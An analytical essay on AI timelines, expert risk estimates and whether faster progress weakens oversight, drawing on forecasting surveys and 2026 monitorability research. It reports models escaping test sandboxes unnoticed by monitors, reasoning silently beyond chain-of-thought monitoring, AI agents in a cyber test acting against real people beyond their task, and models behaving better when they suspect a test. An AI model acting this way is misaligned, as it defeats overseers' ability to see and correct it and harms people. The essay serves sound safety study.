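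### Why an unchanged estimate is ambiguous

The researchers' optimism may never have depended on having time to prepare. Grace and colleagues asked them what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% a slower one. Researchers counting on time to prepare would mostly have chosen a slower pace. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But this is a different survey, and a researcher could want a slowdown because of lost jobs or faked videos without expecting it to help anyone control AI.

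The respondents may also have changed their dates without reconsidering the risk. Using GPT-4 gave them a direct reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but they would have had to think separately about what this meant for control. AI Impacts found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that worried researchers didn't distort the sample. But the result also suggests that many people say 5% when something seems unlikely and they don't want to rule it out. An estimate chosen that way wouldn't change when the expected date moved thirteen years closer.

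Other long-run answers were just as steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The researchers either had settled views on these questions or were giving stock answers.

Good news about control could also have offset the loss of preparation time. In 2023 governments began to discuss regulating AI, and two widely signed open letters warned about its risks. Suppose a researcher had expected 38 years of safety work by a field of constant size, and now expects 24 years by a field twice as large. In the earlier model, if the work is equally relevant, her expected preparation rises from 38 units to 48 despite the shorter timeline.

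The median can also stay flat while individual estimates move in opposite directions, and Grace and colleagues didn't follow the same people from one round to the next. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If shorter timelines had been the main influence, that share should have risen.

### A panel that follows the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Institute's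 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

This scale measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good. The superforecasters moved further than the experts but were also more optimistic, with 70% expecting AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts. They are the clearest case of a group that came to expect larger effects from AI soon and stayed optimistic. However, a person can expect AI to do good overall and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

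The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, dealt directly with catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. This is the most direct statement of the preparation effect by any large group of forecasters. However, the scenarios don't meet the conditions of the fixed-ability test, because they differ in the level of AI as well as its pace. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

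The horizon effect probably explains only part of the fivefold difference. It could explain the whole difference only if the experts thought AGI had just about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2100 after a slow start. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The rest of the difference could come from lost preparation, or from what the experts, like Clara, would learn about AI from rapid progress.

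These estimates also don't look higher than older ones. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 12% for the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of progress, and the superforecasters gave about 2%. Four years later, the LEAP experts' median is 10% even if progress is rapid. Their overall estimate should be somewhere between 2% and 10%, but a weighted average of the scenarios wouldn't be reliable. The panel's 2025 figures for the scenarios were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, but a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how probable it was.

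The comparison is a poor test for the experts because their dates hardly changed. Hadshar reports that the tournament's experts gave a 45.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The LEAP experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it comes, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. The two panels had different members and different criteria for AGI, but these numbers don't show a shorter timeline. The superforecasters went from about 21% by 2050 to roughly 40% by 2047, so their risk estimates ought to have risen. But the Institute's summary of the ninth wave gives median estimates of catastrophe only for the experts.

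### How the 2022 forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to what AI went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on MATH (competition problems)** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
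| **Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects)** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts)** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, however. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50.

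A superforecaster whose low risk estimate relied on slow AI progress now has good reason to raise it. The tournament can't show whether any of them did, because they stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion before that date, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other's views.

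The participants who forecast the 38 questions most accurately were about as worried about existential risk as the others. If mistaken timelines had been the main cause of low risk estimates, one might expect the better forecasters to have given higher ones. But the accuracy scores also cover climate and weapons questions, so they only roughly measure who understood AI.

### Individuals who changed their dates

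Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had also come to think that digital minds might be a better form of intelligence than biological ones, because thousands of copies can share what each one learns. That belief would make AI seem more dangerous whether it arrived in 2030 or 2080, so his shorter timeline was only part of his reason for speaking out.

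In December 2024, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his estimate of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. He answered "Not really, 10% to 20%", although he said in the same interview that progress had been much faster than he expected.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, explicitly linked his worry about short timelines to preparation time. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within years or a few decades. The possibility that it could arrive in five years especially worried him because people would need longer than that to reduce the dangers. Yet in January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic over the past year because of his own research on AI designed to have no goals.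 Comparing only his timelines with his optimism in 2026 could easily obscure his view that preparation time matters.

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In his report, he gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. If he had become certain of this and changed nothing else, his risk estimate would have risen only to about 8%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about what would follow.

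Carlsmith gave no reason for the higher number in the brief note announcing it. His 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes one way such a rise could happen. People often accept an argument that a distant technology is dangerous, but the danger doesn't feel real until they see the technology up close, and then they become much more worried. If they can foresee this, he argues, they should be that worried already. On this account, a nearer date raises a risk estimate by making the danger vivid, whether or not people consider the lost preparation time.

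Others have become more worried about the near future. Paul Christiano, an Anthropic researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that several leading AI pioneers backed his warning. That week, McGreevy (2026) reported an estimate of more than 10% for the next decade in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 would be unlikely to give such a high estimate for that period. When an estimate covers only the next decade, an earlier expected arrival date can raise it steeply, even for someone who thinks preparation is useless.

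Ng and LeCun shortened their timelines but stayed unworried. Ng now expects to wait decades, where he once thought it might be centuries. LeCun, who in 2015 thought human-level AI was not near, wrote on X in October 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates, and noted that this was about what Altman was predicting. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* quoted him bluntly dismissing the idea that AI threatens humanity. This is unsurprising, since neither man's main argument about control depends on a date. LeCun would be most troubled to learn that human-level AI needs no new design, and he still thought that it did.

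### Whether dangerous AI is still decades away

Premise 1, that AI able to escape human control is decades away, has become harder to defend with confidence, but many forecasters still believe something like it. For the LEAP panel, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert's date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Combined with the 80% chance that it does, this date and the others the Forecasting Research Institute gives imply an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

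On those numbers, AGI is more likely than not to be over two decades away. Leaders in AI safety, whose median date was 2033, would disagree. Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, the answer was 17 years away. When they gave other respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. Whether a person accepts premise 1 could therefore depend on which version of the question she saw.

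Recent forecasting errors mostly suggest that the longer AI timelines are too long. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years earlier than the superforecasters' median forecast.

Software forecasts also became outdated quickly. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the eighth LEAP wave opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

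Work in mathematics and programming is unusually easy to check, which helps developers train AI to do it, so fast progress there needn't mean that AI will soon do every office job well. The LEAP experts knew about most of the earlier surprises and still chose 2050. But AI might escape control before it can do every office job, so premise 1 may depend on an earlier date than the one for AGI.

Someone who relies on preparation can take little comfort from the panel's dates, even if they are right for AI able to overpower humanity. Suppose Anna adopts those dates, with a 40% chance of arrival before 2050 and a 40% chance between 2050 and 2100. She keeps her estimates of a 10% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives in the earlier period and 2% if it arrives in the later one. Her estimate of the risk by 2100 then rises from 2.8% to 4.8%. Arrival before 2050 accounts for 4 of those 4.8 points,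 although she still thinks it is less likely than not.

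## Whether faster progress weakens control

Anna thinks AI would be more dangerous if it came early, because people would have had less time to prepare. The past year offers a partial test of this view on weaker systems. AI improved unusually fast in 2026, and several groups measured a decline in how well people could see what it was doing. That decline supports Anna's view only if the fast progress caused it.

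Slower progress makes AI safer on arrival only if the pace of progress is at least part of what makes AI hard to oversee. The difficulty may instead come from how capable the AI is. A club chess player can't spot the trap in a grandmaster's move, whether the grandmaster took five years or thirty to get that good. But pace can cause difficulty too. A hospital that gets a new kind of scanner every month will have trouble even if each scanner is easy to learn, because the next one arrives before the staff have finished learning the last.

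As a rough model, suppose AI gains g points of ability a month on some scale, and people need τ months to learn to oversee each new level. The newest system is then always g × τ points beyond what people can oversee. At 2 points a month and a lag of six months, the gap is 12 points, and halving the speed of progress would halve it. But if no amount of study would let people oversee AI above a certain level, τ is infinite above that level, and slower progress only delays when AI reaches it.

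A year or two of evidence often can't show whether a safeguard is impossible or just slow to invent. A six-month pause will look useless if the safeguard is impossible, but also if it takes twenty years of research. Waiting until 2080 would help a great deal if the safeguard only needs those twenty years.

### What monitors can still see

The AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both. Written reasoning is useful for monitoring because a model planning something forbidden may write down the plan. It becomes less useful if the model can plan without writing or can control what it writes.

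In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, which gave some reason to think that this reasoning would stay useful. Larger models were somewhat better at controlling it, but the ability fell quickly with more post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and with longer thinking.

By November the evidence was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning they are better at predicting text they haven't seen, also reason better without writing. They also found that reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards successful answers, can make models better at controlling what they write, which is close to the opposite of what OpenAI had reported eight months earlier. They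 call the two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent.

According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems in AISI's tests without writing out any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested earlier solved only six-minute problems.

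AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by a codename, reached 32%, so newer models aren't always harder to monitor. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

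Most of this evidence concerns how capable a model is, not how quickly developers reached that capability. If unwritten reasoning improves as loss falls, a model that reached Astra's loss in 2036 would presumably be just as good at it. But how easily a model can be monitored also depends on how it is run. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model uses more computing power to do so.

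So developers can make their models somewhat easier to monitor by spending more, and the pace of progress may affect whether they do. A company with a rival three months behind has a reason to choose a cheaper model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI did pay for some extra oversight of Astra. It says in its safety report that it added monitoring wherever outside customers let the model use tools, at "significant compute cost". It also notes that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

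### How fast AI improved in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses provide evidence that progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports these losses for 13 of the company's models, measured on a sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old rate.

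AI's abilities almost certainly didn't grow seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability. The old line was flat partly because loss didn't measure most of what was improving.

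Broader measures suggest a smaller speedup, probably closer to two or three times than seven. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indices of ability show no break like the one in the loss data. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), which summarizes a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before because AI helps to build them.

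The burst may not last, either. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, OpenAI was catching up in 2026, and progress could slow again. Ord suspects the bend is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small.

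For monitoring, though, loss may be the right measure, because Wang and colleagues link it to unwritten reasoning. Combined with Cotra and Denain's result, their finding suggests that models learned to reason silently so quickly in 2026 because pretraining sped up. Neither study tested this inference. Showing that pace itself weakens oversight would also require comparing equally capable models developed at different speeds.

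Some evidence suggests that AI became able to do longer tasks without written reasoning sooner than people expected. Using data up to April 2026, a group of researchers forecast how long these tasks could be, measured by the time a person needs to do them. They expected that the length might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, or 8 minutes to an hour if they allow for more uncertainty. AISI was similarly surprised. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts to set out how oversight was likely to weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reported that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

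If Astra's silent reasoning had arrived around 2030, as forecast, its written reasoning would have been no more informative than it is now, but researchers would have had about four more years to find a substitute for monitoring it. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote when the company released Astra that monitoring written reasoning was a core part of its safety strategy and "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reported. Slower progress would therefore have helped only if a substitute exists to be found; otherwise, silent reasoning weakens control whenever it arrives. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are one candidate, though Anthropic doesn't yet trust them as its main defense.

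### Failures that people fixed

Some of the failures of 2026 clearly resulted from the pace of development, because people fixed them within months using methods they already had. In October, METR reported on a three-week test in which two outside researchers looked for gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all. It now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and it didn't have to invent anything to do so.

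AISI had to fix its own procedures too. In one of its cybersecurity tests in July, AI agents with internet access went well beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI reported this in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor evaluations while they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1, AISI could resume most of its testing.

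Models may have improved as well. When AISI replayed the July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Their outputs also more often described the scenario as a likely test, so some of the improvement may disappear in situations that a model treats as real. A fix to a model's goals is much more useful to someone who relies on preparation than good behavior under observation, and the replay can't fully separate the two.

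These repairs took roughly two or three months each, about as long as OpenAI took to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A lag of one generation is tolerable while the systems can do only limited damage. It would be far less tolerable for AI that could overpower humanity, since people might not get a chance to repair anything afterwards.

The amount of work to oversee is also growing quickly. The AISI letter, as ai-monitor summarizes it, cites OpenAI's statement that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agent work per workday, up from half a day at the start of the year, which is a doubling about every three months. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development with people only supervising, up from less than 1% in February, and about 30,000 agents work at the same time on its internal platform. If a monitoring system for today's workload takes three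 months to build, the workload will have doubled by the time the system is ready.

None of this requires decades of preparation. If most failures were like OpenAI's unmonitored training runs, six more months would be enough to fix nearly all of them, and AI arriving in 2040 would be about as safe as AI arriving in 2080. To justify much more optimism about 2080, a forecaster would have to show that some problems take decades to solve and that people will solve them by then.

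### What a delay buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", which treats control as a problem of pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but he still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

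Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

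In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project how long each step would delay more powerful AI. The table gives his median estimates.

| Step | Effect on arrival dates |
|---|---|
| **One training run starts six weeks late while other research continues** | AI with dangerous abilities arrives 2–3 days later. |
| **Each new model waits 14 days before helping with AI research** | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. |
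| **Each new model waits 60–90 days** | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later. |

In Lifland's model, delaying one training run by six weeks delays dangerous AI by only two or three days, because most of the work that determines when it arrives continues during the wait. Researchers keep looking for better training methods and running smaller experiments, and Anthropic can use whatever they find when the run starts in January. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay to dangerous AI.

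The 14-day wait achieves more because it slows the research itself. Each new model speeds up development of the next, so holding back every model for two weeks delays all the later steps. In his figures, Lifland assumes that the wait continues throughout the period in which AI comes to automate its own development. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

The six weeks give Anthropic's staff more time to improve security and monitoring before that model exists. But a forecaster concerned with AI that could overpower humanity should count something closer to the two or three days. If each year of research removes one percentage point of risk, as McAleese guesses, three days remove less than a hundredth of a point. The 60-to-90-day rule would remove about 0.4 points if it delayed such AI by five months.

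Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks they are much too short. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks this would probably require an international agreement. Amodei seems to expect a fairly short τ, while Lifland expects a long one. The repairs of 2026 don't settle this disagreement, because they show a short lag only for problems that people already knew how to solve.

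Pachocki suggested instead that developers agree on a series of limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and that no developer cross a limit until it has reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. If oversight lagged by six months, progress would be delayed by about as long, and if nobody could ever oversee models beyond some limit, progress would stop there. The rule would therefore work without anyone first deciding whether the problem is the level of capability or the pace of progress, provided that the milestones measure oversight well.

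In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and welcomed shared measures, but he sees problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so companies that reached the limit would have an incentive to get more out of it. They could also use the time at the limit to find better training methods. Wang and colleagues' results make the first problem more serious, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's control over its written reasoning. A limit on loss alone might hold back silent reasoning while encouraging developers to train models that reveal less in their written reasoning.

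### Whether speed also helps the overseers

The best argument that pace doesn't matter is that AI speeds up safety work along with everything else. In the example with a six-month lag, AI gains 2 points a month and stays 12 points ahead of oversight. If AI improves twice as fast but also cuts the lag to three months, it gains 4 points a month and the gap is still 12 points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model relies on a similar assumption.

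Some safety tools have improved quickly. In AISI's tests, experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about what it does next. They tried it on three models that had become less monitorable, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't give the model practice at fooling one.

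If this works on the strongest models, the pace of progress was responsible for part of the decline in monitorability, since the remedy came only months after the problem. But these were test models, and a model that learns to write more informative reasoning can still reason without writing. According to Ifeng, AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

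AI is also unlikely to shorten every part of the lag equally. Suppose four of the six months are research, which AI can do twice as fast, and people need the other two to review the results and agree to use them. If AI progress doubles in speed, the lag falls to four months, and at 4 points a month the gap is 16 points. That is a third more than before, but less than the 24 points it would be if AI gave overseers no help. The more the remaining work depends on regulators, courts or long trials in ordinary use, the closer the gap gets to 24.

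People who favor fast progress can also argue that it brings warnings earlier. If AI had improved more slowly, the agents that misbehaved in 2026 might not have existed until 2030, and the repairs that followed might not have come until then either.

But as with Collingridge's dilemma, control depends on the time between the warning and the danger, and doubling the speed of progress halves that time. Faster progress now would lengthen it only by slowing later progress, as Altman hoped it would by using up the compute overhang.
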